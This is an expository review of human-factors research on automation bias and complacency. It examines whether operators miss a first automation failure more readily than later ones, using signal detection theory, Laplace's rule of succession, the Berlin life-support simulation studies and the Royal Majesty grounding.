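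Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form, but neither fits a student who opens every reading and takes in none of them. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence, which they regard as negligence. In the strong form, which they find most troubling, people follow the system despite being aware of contrary evidence, and so hand their judgement over to the machine. A student who did the checks is hard to call negligent in the usual sense, but can't have deferred to the aid over evidence that never registered. In the second Berlin experiment, four students opened every reading without taking any in, and one fitted the strong form.

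Discounting could be more common in professional work, where the contrary evidence is often a matter of judgement. A shadow on a mammogram, unlike a nitrogen flow with a standard level, can be read in more than one way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions from an AI system for reading mammograms. The suggestions made radiologists of all levels of experience less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Because the radiologists all have the image in front of them, a click log would not help to distinguish one who didn't look properly from one who looked, had doubts and followed the suggestion anyway. The result is also about wrong suggestions in general, not the first one.

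### Wrong advice against missing advice

In Skitka's experiment, students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed 41 per cent of the events the system failed to flag. This suggests that wrong advice does more harm than silence, but the two percentages come from different events, and neither measures how students responded to the first failure. Another weakness of earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice is that people did not expect the two kinds of error equally.

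In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control task, some with an aid and some without. The aid was right for several trials in a row, so that people came to depend on it, and then it failed unexpectedly. For one group it gave a wrong diagnosis, and for another it gave none. While the aid was right, it made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Its first failure made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who got no diagnosis took longer to reach their own.

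The likely reason is that a person with no diagnosis still has to find the cause of the fault. Without the aid, they lose time and some accuracy because they are out of practice or have fallen behind. A wrong diagnosis gives them a cause, and it looks just like the correct diagnoses that came before.

The result may not carry over to alarms. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms caused more trouble than misses in earlier work on alerting systems, but much of that is probably due to the cry-wolf effect, which cannot arise at a first failure. Missing advice in the 2015 experiment was also much easier to notice than an alarm that doesn't sound, because people were used to getting a diagnosis and had a fault to deal with. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no such prompt when the position alarm stayed quiet, so the milder harm from missing advice can't be used to predict how people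 waiting for an alarm would fare.

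## How a clean record lowers the expectation of failure

The Berlin students had seen the aid make 18 correct diagnoses before its first error, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had received accurate positions for about three years. People who have seen a system work many times have good reason to expect it to work again, and some reason to spend less time checking it. Part of what looks like carelessness at a first failure may therefore be sensible reasoning from experience.

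### Rare faults need stronger evidence

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain. It distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the signal from everything else, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a signal.

Suppose a gauge reads 100 on average when a machine is healthy and 120 when it has a fault, with a standard deviation of 10 in both states. A reading of 115 could come from either state. If the machine is faulty half the time, an operator makes the fewest mistakes by reporting a fault whenever the gauge reads above 110. That operator will miss 16 per cent of the faults and raise a false alarm on 16 per cent of the healthy readings.

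Now suppose the machine is faulty only one time in 20. The odds are 19 to 1 against a fault, and the best cut-off rises by (10²/20) × ln 19, or 14.7, to about 125. False alarms fall to 0.7 per cent of healthy readings, but the operator now misses 68 per cent of the faults, even though the gauge is as easy to read as before. The higher cut-off still leads to fewer mistakes overall, with the operator wrong about 4 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent with the old cut-off. This calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss were 19 times worse, the best cut-off would go back to 110.

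People searching pictures also miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the same problem even in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

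*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets were rare, usually appearing in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, with searches where they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there", with an effect size of 1.80 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). Their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The shift was greater when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right.

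The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. But Caruso and colleagues calculated that nearly all future studies should find a shift in the same direction, so there is little doubt that it exists.

One explanation for the misses is a higher criterion, and another is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner. Stopping sooner can't fully explain misses by someone supervising a machine, because a person watching a changing display never reaches the end of a search. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reports that the effect also occurs in moving displays and attributes it to how strongly an item has to register before the person responds.

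Inattention is a more serious rival explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 online displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for some people and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and also when their minds had wandered. But the statistical model that best predicted whether they found it used only mind wandering, not the T's rarity.

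Dewis and colleagues expected mind wandering to explain some of the effect and were surprised that it appeared to explain nearly all of it. They did not conclude that it did, because the best models usually won by small margins and two decades of work supported the rival explanation, a shift in the criterion. Their design also put that explanation at a disadvantage, because the criterion shifts least without feedback, and they gave people none so that nobody would start blaming mistakes on a wandering mind. Rarity was linked to mind wandering in the displays with a T, but not in the far more numerous displays without one. Similarly, in the French drone experiment, people's minds wandered about as often whether the autopilot made many mistakes or few.

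Both explanations can be true, but they predict different misses. A raised criterion makes people dismiss doubtful readings that they have looked at properly, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* dismissed his failure to see an expected buoy, while mind wandering makes them miss clear readings.

### What a run of successes is worth

In the gauge example, the operator knew how often the machine was faulty. A user of a new system has to estimate the failure rate from its record, which may contain no failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to do this in the eighteenth century. If a user with no prior knowledge treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then sees *n* successes and no failures, the estimated chance that the next output is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2).

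This result is the average of all possible failure rates *p*, each weighted by the probability that it would have produced the clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. High failure rates soon count for little, because a system that fails half the time almost never gets 20 outputs right in a row. The estimate falls from 50 per cent before the first use to 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, after 20 successes, but it never reaches zero.

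An estimate of 4.5 per cent is an average over possible failure rates, some of which are much higher. A system that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 20 outputs right in a row, so at 95 per cent confidence, 20 successes are compatible with any failure rate up to about 14 per cent. A user who has seen 20 correct outputs and feels sure that the system almost never fails is much more confident than the evidence justifies.

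Few users start with no knowledge of the system, though. An airline pilot knows that regulators have certified the autopilot and that thousands of colleagues have used it. If that knowledge counts as much as a record of one failure in 100 uses, the pilot's estimate of the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and falls to 1/120, or 0.8 per cent, after 20 successes. Prior knowledge can affect the estimate far more than the user's own experience, and it can also be wrong.

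The rule also assumes that every occasion carries the same risk, but real failures often cluster. After the *Royal Majesty*'s antenna cable separated, every position was suspect, and the three good years were little evidence of how the receiver would behave without satellite signals.

People probably don't apply Laplace's rule in their heads. Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, discuss an influential learning model called the delta rule. In this model, people move their estimate part of the way towards what just happened after each experience, so the estimate is a running average that gives more weight to recent experiences. Some experiments suggest that people's estimates shift in steps instead, though Strickland and colleagues point out that the steps may come from the design of those experiments.

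The two rules diverge over a long clean run. If a person starts with a 50 per cent estimate of failure and lowers it by a tenth of its value after each success (a rate chosen for illustration), their estimate after 20 successes is 6.1 per cent, slightly more cautious than Laplace's 4.5. After 48 successes it is 0.3 per cent, while Laplace's rule still gives 2 per cent. This person becomes much surer than the record justifies, because their estimate shrinks by the same proportion with each success, which is faster than the evidence accumulates.

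### When checking stops paying

Checking takes time, so it isn't always worth doing. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should do a failure-detection task, based on the probabilities of misses and false alarms, the value of each outcome and the prior probability of failure. A user can apply the same quantities to decide when to stop checking.

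Suppose a missed failure wastes 100 minutes, and a check takes 2 minutes and always reveals a failure if there is one. A check is then worth making if the chance of failure is more than 2 per cent. By Laplace's rule, the estimated chance falls to 2 per cent after 48 successes with no failures.

| Successes in a row, all checked | Estimated chance that the next output is wrong | Highest failure rate compatible with the record (95% confidence) | Average gain from checking the next output |
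|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 2.5 |
| 48 | 2.0% | 6% | 0 |
| 149 | 0.7% | 2% | −1.3 |

A user who follows this reasoning will check the first 48 outputs and then stop. If the system's true failure rate is 1 per cent, there is a 62 per cent chance that all 48 will be correct, in which case the user will miss the first failure. The user will still have done well to stop, because each further check would have cost 2 to prevent an average loss of 1.

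If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, the chance of 48 clean outputs is only 9 per cent. But a user who happens to see them will stop checking too, and will then lose an average of 5 per output to save 2 per check. Both users reasoned the same way from the same record, and an investigator who looks only at the missed failure can't tell them apart.

The figure of 48 depends on the costs and on how many failures a check catches. If a missed failure costs 10,000, checking is worthwhile until almost 5,000 successes. If a check catches only half of the failures, checking is worthwhile only until 23. The calculation also leaves out what the user learns about the system from a check, which is useful if they will rely on it for years. A pilot calculating for one flight should therefore stop checking earlier than an airline calculating for a fleet.

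### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed signal does not prove complacency, because even a perfect monitor will miss some. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, and a fault may come and go while they are rightly looking at something else.

Suppose an operator has four equally important displays and looks at each for five seconds in turn. Each display then goes unwatched for 15 seconds in every 20-second cycle. Even with this best possible routine, the operator will miss a quarter of the faults that show for ten seconds, because they begin and end inside that gap.

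Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers should infer complacency only when a person checks less often than the optimal rate, which depends on how quickly each display changes, how likely it is to show a fault, and what is lost by looking and by missing a fault. Moray later called people who check more often than the optimal rate sceptical and those who check at that rate "eutactic". In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Moray and Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

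The argument was a fair criticism of the early experiments. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted how many malfunctions people detected but did not measure how often they looked at the gauges, so their participants could have been looking as often as the other two tasks allowed.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that evidence of complacency needs a measure of monitoring as well as a count of misses. But they did not require the standard in their definition to be the optimal rate of checking, which is very hard to calculate for a cockpit or a control room. They cited experiments that had measured checking directly, such as those that tracked air traffic controllers' eyes or logged clicks in the Berlin simulation.

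The Berlin standard addresses the complaint about measurement better than the complaint about blame. It requires opening every reading needed to verify a diagnosis, but it doesn't settle whether verifying was worth the effort after 18 correct diagnoses in a row. By a calculation like the one above, a student who fell short of the standard by skipping a reading might still have been right to skip it. However, the experimenters had told everyone to check each diagnosis, and an employer can do the same. The employer usually bears most of the loss from a missed failure, so it has reason to want more checking than a tired operator would choose. Under the 2010 definition, complacency is then a failure to meet an obligation, and an operator can be both complacent and rational.

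*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the optimal monitoring rate in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. According to the model, people should look at the automated task equally often whatever its reliability. When the modellers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a more "expensive" way.

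It seems odd that reliability should make no difference, since the calculation above depends almost entirely on it. The explanation may be that the automation in this line of research was so unreliable. Even at its more reliable setting, the routine in the 1993 experiment missed about one malfunction in eight. That is far above the break-even point of 2 per cent for costs of 100 and 2, so a sensible person would keep checking at either setting. Moray and Inagaki's defence therefore works best for systems that fail very rarely, but most of the experiments they criticised used systems that failed often.

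### Where people look

Christopher Wickens and colleagues tried to predict where people look with their SEEV model, named for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens (2021) summarises it in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. People are more likely to look at a display if it catches the eye, if something often happens there, and if it matters to an important task. They are less likely to look if looking there takes effort, for example because the display is far from where they are already looking.

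Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor would use something close to expectancy and value, and real people depart from it because of salience and effort. A clean record lowers expectancy, because a display that has never shown an error gives people little reason to look at it. Under the model, people will rarely look at a quiet display at the edge of their view, even if it is valuable. The GPS status letters on the *Royal Majesty* had little to draw attention to them except their value.

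In an experiment by Wickens and colleagues, people practised for several hours moving a simulated robot arm. Some steered it by hand, some followed a guidance line, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After six trials with correct coordinates, the first failure came on the seventh, when wrong coordinates led the arm towards a table. The researchers used the SEEV model to predict how late people in each condition would look at the display that showed the arm going wrong, and so how often they would hit something or come close. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.97.

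That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only three conditions, and three points often fall near a line by chance. People also generally did worse than the model predicted. Wickens explains this by saying, "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." The *Royal Majesty*'s officers, who went to the GPS receiver every hour, fit this description too.

### Outputs that nobody checked

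The arithmetic so far applies to a user who saw each success. Many users instead accept an output without checking it and count it in the system's favour if nothing bad happens that they know of. But their experience would be the same whether the output was right or wrong, so it isn't evidence for either.

A user checks 48 outputs, finds them all correct, and then accepts 1,000 more without checking. If all 1,048 count as successes, the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 1,050, or about 0.1 per cent. If only the checked ones count, it is still 2 per cent. If the work then becomes more important and the loss from a missed failure doubles from 100 to 200, the break-even chance of failure, above which checking is worthwhile, drops to 1 per cent. The user should start checking again because 2 per cent is above that threshold, but the inflated count of successes makes checking look like a waste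 of time.

A user who verified ten outputs and then relied on the system for a year has an even weaker case for not checking. Their estimate of the failure rate is still 8.3 per cent, at which checking is clearly worthwhile. Their decision to stop was never justified, and a year of apparent success without checks does not change that.

An uneventful year supports some trust even if nobody checked the outputs, because some failures come to light on their own, as when a customer complains or a machine stops. If half of all failures would surface this way, 100 quiet outputs are roughly as much evidence as 50 checked ones. However, they are evidence only about the kinds of failure that would have surfaced. A user who glances at each output and sees nothing absurd has evidence that the system seldom makes absurd errors, but hardly any about subtle ones. A quiet period provides almost no evidence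 about silent failures whose consequences appear late or somewhere else.

Checks that draw on the same source as the output share its weaknesses. The hourly fixes on the *Royal Majesty*'s chart therefore added no successes to the system's record, whereas a comparison with the Loran-C would have either added one or revealed a failure.

As a clean record grows longer, the user may expect fewer failures and check less often. They then have fewer chances to see an error, which helps keep the record looking clean. Laplace's rule avoids this problem if the user counts only the outputs they checked, because the estimated chance of failure stops falling when the checks stop.

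It is uncertain how far people treat assumed successes as confirmed ones, because few experiments have separated the two. Studies of rare targets offer an indirect clue. Caruso and colleagues think that feedback after every trial strengthens the shift towards answering "nothing there" because it keeps confirming that the target was absent. Without feedback, people can judge only from their own answers, and may take a long run of "absent" as a sign that they are missing things. In some tasks where people sort ambiguous items one at a time without feedback, such as judging whether a face looks threatening, they even start to see the rare category more often as it becomes rarer. This reversal does not occur reliably in visual search.

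This suggests that people don't treat unconfirmed answers quite like confirmed ones. But the people in those studies were judging their own answers, which people doubt fairly easily. A user who accepts a machine's output has given no answer of their own to doubt.

### Expecting failure at a particular time

Most experiments on reliability can't show whether expectation itself affects detection. People who use a more reliable system expect fewer failures, but they also see fewer, and so have less practice at catching them. Vanessa Bowden and colleagues separated expectation from practice in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023). Their participants did a simulated air traffic control task, some with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed once, by missing a conflict.

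The researchers changed only what they told people. Some participants learned that the automation's reliability would be constant and others that it would vary, and the single failure came when they had been led to expect either high or low reliability. The automation actually performed equally well in both cases until it failed. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. They trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and their trust rose as the session went on without an error.

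This is the most direct evidence that a lowered expectation of failure makes a first failure harder to catch. It fits the signal detection account, in which people who think a failure is likely need less evidence to report one. It also fits SEEV, since people who expect an error may look more often. The detection result alone isn't enough to choose between the two accounts.

Bowden and colleagues' result shows that people can look out for a failure they have never seen if they have been told when to expect it. But the supervisor of a reliable machine usually forms expectations from its record rather than from instructions, and the two may work differently. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites evidence that learning how common a target is from experience affects people's search differently from learning it from instructions.

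## Whether the first failure is harder to catch than the second

Bowden and colleagues found that people catch a failure more often when they expect the automation to be unreliable. Seeing the automation fail ought to make them expect this, so the same person should do better at a second failure than at an equally detectable first one. This prediction is the performance meaning of the first-failure effect.

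The fact that people miss a first failure does not prove that it is harder to catch than the second, because people miss later failures too, as they did in the 1993 flight simulation. A first failure may also be missed because it is hard to see. Researchers need a comparison with people who work without the automation to show that the automation is responsible, and a comparison with a second failure to show that being first matters.

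Some of the best-known studies of first failures did not compare them with second failures. In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 study, each participant saw only one failure. In the 2015 process-control experiment, Wickens and colleagues measured how an aid's first failure affected people's speed, accuracy and workload. The first failure did cause harm, but a second might have caused just as much.

The two failures in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment were not equally easy to detect. Students with the aid missed only the second, which looks like the opposite of a first-failure effect, but that failure came near the end of a two-hour watch, and students without the aid missed it about as often.

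### Two feedback loops

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey offer an explanation of why a first failure should be harder to catch. In their model, two feedback loops affect the attention a person gives an automated system.

One feedback loop lowers attention. The system gives good advice, so the person trusts it more and puts less effort into checking it. Because the system is nearly always right, skipped checks rarely have bad consequences, so the person learns that skipping them is safe and skips more. Manzey and colleagues describe the process as self-amplifying and compare it to "learned carelessness", a concept that Luedtke and Moebus used in 2005.

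The other loop restores attention. When the person notices a failure, their trust falls and they check more. Manzey and colleagues expected this loop to be much stronger, because earlier experiments had shown that a single failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust.

This lopsided response can be rational. Under Laplace's rule, a user who has checked 20 correct outputs estimates a 4.5 per cent chance that the next one is wrong. One failure raises the estimate to 8.7 per cent, and it takes 21 more successes to bring it back to 4.5. Learned carelessness is harder to defend, because it grows whenever nothing bad happens, even if nobody checked, so users are in effect counting unchecked outputs as successes.

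The model predicts that users are more likely to miss a failure after a longer run of uneventful use, and less likely to miss one after noticing an earlier failure.

### First and second failures in the Berlin simulation

Reichenbach and colleagues tested both predictions in 2010 with 88 engineering students and the simulated spacecraft life-support system. On the first day the students spent about four hours learning to run the system and to diagnose seven faults without help. On the second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued. On the third day they first used the automated aid, which diagnosed each fault and carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The aid made no mistakes in a short practice session, though the researchers warned the students that it was not perfect.

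The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Two groups worked for half an hour, in which the aid diagnosed five faults correctly before it got one wrong. The other two worked for two hours and saw 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one. In one of the half-hour groups and one of the two-hour groups, the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault, so the wrong diagnosis at the end was the second failure for half the students and the first for the rest. All the students had been led to expect two and a half hours of work, so they could not guess that the end was near.

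The table gives the number of students who made a commission error by accepting the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis. This is probably the clearest evidence for the first-failure effect, but it rests on 11 errors. The difference was statistically significant, but it would not have been under the researchers' own test if one more student who had seen an earlier failure had made the error.

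Contrary to the prediction about uneventful use, students did not err more often after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Six of 44 erred after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 after 20. Among students meeting their first failure, six erred after the shorter run and three after the longer one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Carelessness might set in within the first five diagnoses and then level off, or it might take months to develop, which no laboratory session can imitate. The groups were also too small to rule out a real effect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 15 to 25 per cent would require about 250 people in each group.

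Nearly all of the benefit of an earlier failure came from the half-hour sessions, where there were six errors without an earlier failure and none with one. In the two-hour sessions, there were three without and two with. Perhaps the benefit fades as users see more correct diagnoses, which would be consistent with the model. With so few errors, it is just as possible that the smaller difference in the two-hour sessions was due to chance.

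### What the earlier failure changed

The researchers think that an early failure made students check more and that the extra checking protected them. They compared the two groups that worked for two hours, counting only the faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Students who had not yet seen a failure skipped 8.0 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 2.6 per cent for students who had. The students who checked more did not take significantly longer.

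Trust followed a different course. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. The researchers mixed the question in with 17 others about the simulation so that the students wouldn't guess its importance. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. The failure at the end pushed it slightly below its starting point, so one error cancelled the gain from 20 correct diagnoses. In the group with an early failure, trust fell at once, recovered slowly, and stayed below the other group's ratings until that group had its own failure.

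The early-failure group kept checking as its trust recovered, but that does not establish that the checking prevented errors. The researchers compared checking between two groups that made almost the same number of errors, three and two. The large difference in errors was between the half-hour groups, for which they reported no comparison of checking.

The students' clicks also give little sign of the loop that lowers attention. In the group without an early failure, trust rose from block to block, but the share of necessary readings that the students opened did not reliably fall. Similarly, in Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiment, 42 aided students opened fewer and fewer of the helpful but inessential readings over three blocks with a reliable aid, but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues interpreted this as efficiency, since the students had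 learned which readings they needed and opened fewer of the others.

But clicks show only whether a student opened a reading, and four of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed without taking it in. If uneventful use mainly makes people read less attentively, a click log wouldn't capture most of its effect. An earlier failure might help by making people take in what they open, but the researchers analysed the 11 errors together, so their figures don't show whether it works this way or by making people open more readings.

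Results from the same simulation also vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the order of failures. In the earlier experiment, 14 students used the same version of the aid and met its first failure after 18 correct diagnoses. Five of them (36 per cent) accepted it. In the 2010 experiment, 3 of 22 students (14 per cent) accepted the first failure, which came after 20 correct diagnoses. The 2010 students had an extra day of training and had taken a practical test, which may account for the difference. Still, this difference is larger than the overall difference between first and second failures in the 2010 data.

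### Support and doubt from other experiments

The other experiments that researchers cite in favour of the effect are less direct. One is Molloy and Parasuraman's, which had a single failure. Another is by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, who in 2007 had people make military command decisions with several kinds of automated aid. Accurate advice improved performance, but when the advice was wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid, Manzey and colleagues report. This is good evidence that automation can leave people worse off when it fails. But testing whether the first failure is harder to catch than the second requires comparing an early wrong recommendation with a later one, and performance could fall equally far below the unaided level at both.

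On the other side, researchers cite two simulator studies of free flight, in which pilots must keep clear of other aircraft without a controller's help. In the earlier one, *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000), pilots used a cockpit display that predicted the paths of their own aircraft and an approaching one. Accurate predictions improved the pilots' flying and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, the predictions were occasionally wrong. Performance suffered somewhat, particularly when the wrong prediction concerned a complicated conflict, so the pilots were plainly giving the predictor a lot of their attention.

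However, the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was, and they divided their attention fairly sensibly between it and the raw data on the aircraft's actual positions. That makes a large first-failure effect less likely, because pilots who already pay enough attention to the raw data have little to learn from the first error. Wickens, Helleberg and Xu published the other study in 2002, and researchers cite it for the same conclusion.

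These null results and the Berlin result may not conflict. The Berlin students also knew that their aid was imperfect, but only in general terms, and after a practice session in which it was always right. A pilot who knows roughly how often a predictor errs has more useful information, and may find the first error no more surprising than the second. If so, the effect should be large for people who think a system practically never fails, and small or absent for people who have a realistic estimate of its failure rate.

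Wickens and Xu's 2002 review found only a weak link between how reliable automation was and how much harm its failures did. This fits poorly with any theory based on surprise, since failures of the most reliable systems should be the most surprising and so the most damaging. It agrees with the Berlin finding that a failure after 20 correct diagnoses did no more harm than one after five. But few laboratory systems are nearly as reliable as a certified cockpit instrument, and the link could be stronger at that level of reliability.

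### Why the question is hard to settle

A person can meet a given system's first failure only once, so each volunteer in a study of first failures supplies a single yes or no. In most psychology experiments, each volunteer answers the same kind of question dozens or hundreds of times, and averaging the answers reduces the effect of luck. Reichenbach and colleagues trained 88 people over three days and paid each of them €70, but got only one such answer from each person at the final failure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, they would have needed about 75 people on each side of the comparison, but they had 44.

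Comparing the two failures is also difficult because the second always comes later, when the user has had more practice and may be more tired. Repeating the same fault makes it easier to recognise the second time, but if the faults differ, one may be harder to spot than the other. Experimenters can reduce the problem by giving half the volunteers the two faults in the opposite order, and by having some people work without automation to see how hard each fault is to spot.

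A user who has noticed one failure expects another, and has also learned what a wrong diagnosis looks like next to the readings that contradict it, and perhaps what to do about it. In the Berlin simulation the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order, so students who accepted the wrong first diagnosis should soon have realised their mistake. Their better performance later could come from being less surprised, understanding failures better, or both.

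Volunteers also know that they are in an experiment. Many will suspect that something is going to go wrong, especially if they read in the instructions that the aid is imperfect, and this should make a first failure easier to catch in a laboratory than at work. Once the aid has failed, some will conclude that the experiment is about catching its errors and will watch for the next one more closely than they would in a job. The early suspicion makes the difference between the first and second failures look smaller than it is, while the later one makes it look larger, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

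Researchers who use records from real workplaces avoid the suspicion but may run into a selection problem if they measure detection of the second failure only among people who caught the first. Suppose half of 100 operators are careful and catch 90 per cent of failures, and half are careless and catch 30 per cent. Sixty of them catch the first failure, 45 careful and 15 careless. On average, 45 of those 60, or 75 per cent, will catch the second. Detection seems to have risen from 60 to 75 per cent although nobody has learned anything, because the operators who caught the first failure were mostly the careful ones. An experiment avoids this only if it follows everybody, as the Berlin researchers did.

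### Separating surprise from learning what a failure looks like

An experiment could separate expecting a failure from knowing what one looks like by giving people one without the other before they all face the same failure. One group would get only the usual remark that the aid is not perfect. A second would hear from a credible experimenter that the aid was going to make a mistake during the session, but would get no example. A third would study a wrong diagnosis and the readings that refute it, presented as the work of an older aid that the designers had since replaced, so they would know what a failure looks like without having much reason to expect one. The last group would experience a real failure early in the session.

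If the first failure is hard to catch because it is surprising, people who were only told to expect a mistake should do about as well as those who had experienced one, and people who only studied an example should do little better than the group given neither. If it is hard to catch because people don't recognize it, the example should help but the announcement should not. A benefit only for people who had experienced a real failure would suggest that neither explanation is enough alone, or that being caught out by a failure teaches something that an announcement or example doesn't.

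Existing studies have used parts of this design. Bowden and colleagues used instructions to change what people expected and found that this improved detection, so surprise probably accounts for some of the difficulty. The Berlin group found in 2008 that people were less likely to skip checks if the aid had failed during their training, but a failure in training changes both expectation and understanding.

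A simpler variation would change the kind of early failure. For the first fault, the aid would give some people no diagnosis and others a wrong one. Everyone would then get a wrong diagnosis at the end. Missing advice teaches people that the aid can fail but gives them no practice in spotting false advice. If it protected them almost as well as an earlier wrong diagnosis did, most of the protection would come from expecting the aid to fail.

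Either design would need several hundred people if the differences are as large as those in Berlin, and many more if they are smaller. Detecting a fall in errors from 10 to 5 per cent, for instance, takes more than 400 people per group. Experimenters can recruit that many online for a simple task, but people who have spent five minutes learning it lack a trained operator's skill and years of uneventful use.

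## Whether more automation makes the first failure worse

Researchers compare automated systems by their degree of automation, which is how much of the work the system does in place of the person. Some systems only display information, while others make decisions and act on them. A user who leaves more of the work to a system may be slower to notice its first failure and less ready to take over.

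### Stages and levels

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They called the amount of work the machine does at each stage its level. Wickens gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. If the aid only helps pilots assess the situation, a low-level version displays all nearby aircraft and a high-level version displays only the one most likely to be a threat. If it also helps them decide what to do, a low-level version offers options, such as climbing or turning left. A high-level version chooses for them, calls out "climb, climb", and may fly the manoeuvre.

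The degree of automation rises when an aid works at a later stage, or at a higher level within the same stage. Researchers can use this to rank aids but not to measure how much they differ, and some pairs have no clear order. For example, the aid that picks out the greatest threat works at a higher level than the one that offers a choice of manoeuvres, but at an earlier stage.

Aids that work at later stages can also seem wrong more often. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, but a recommended treatment also depends on how bad each possible outcome would be. A doctor who worries more about unnecessary surgery than the system's designers did will disagree with some of its recommendations even when its diagnoses are correct.

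### The lumberjack hypothesis

Wickens and colleagues proposed that the more a system does, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm it does when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

One explanation is that automation takes people "out of the loop", so they are less closely involved in the task. They look at the process less, so they notice a fault later. They also understand the situation less well, because people remember what they did themselves better than what they watched. They also lose skill at the work they have handed over. This usually takes months or years, so experiments lasting a few hours probably reveal little of it.

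A system can still be worth using even if its failures are worse. Suppose fuller automation saves one minute each time it works and loses an extra 200 minutes each time it fails. It then saves time on average if it fails less than once in 201 uses. To choose a degree of automation, a designer therefore needs to estimate both the failure rate and the extra harm from each failure.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the hypothesis by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment once by degree of automation and once by results, treating two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1.

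While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with a higher degree of automation, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down completely and they had to do the task by hand, they tended to perform worse with a higher degree, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments, five of which found the predicted loss. Both results support the hypothesis, but the evidence about failures is thinner and comes from breakdowns, which are more obvious than a wrong recommendation or a silent failure.

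Degree of automation was even more weakly linked to situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Across 11 experiments the correlation was −0.29, which was only just statistically significant. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

The researchers also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness. So some experiments used people's poor handling of failures to measure the lost awareness that is supposed to explain it. Wickens has since called the link weak and noted that correlation does not show causation.

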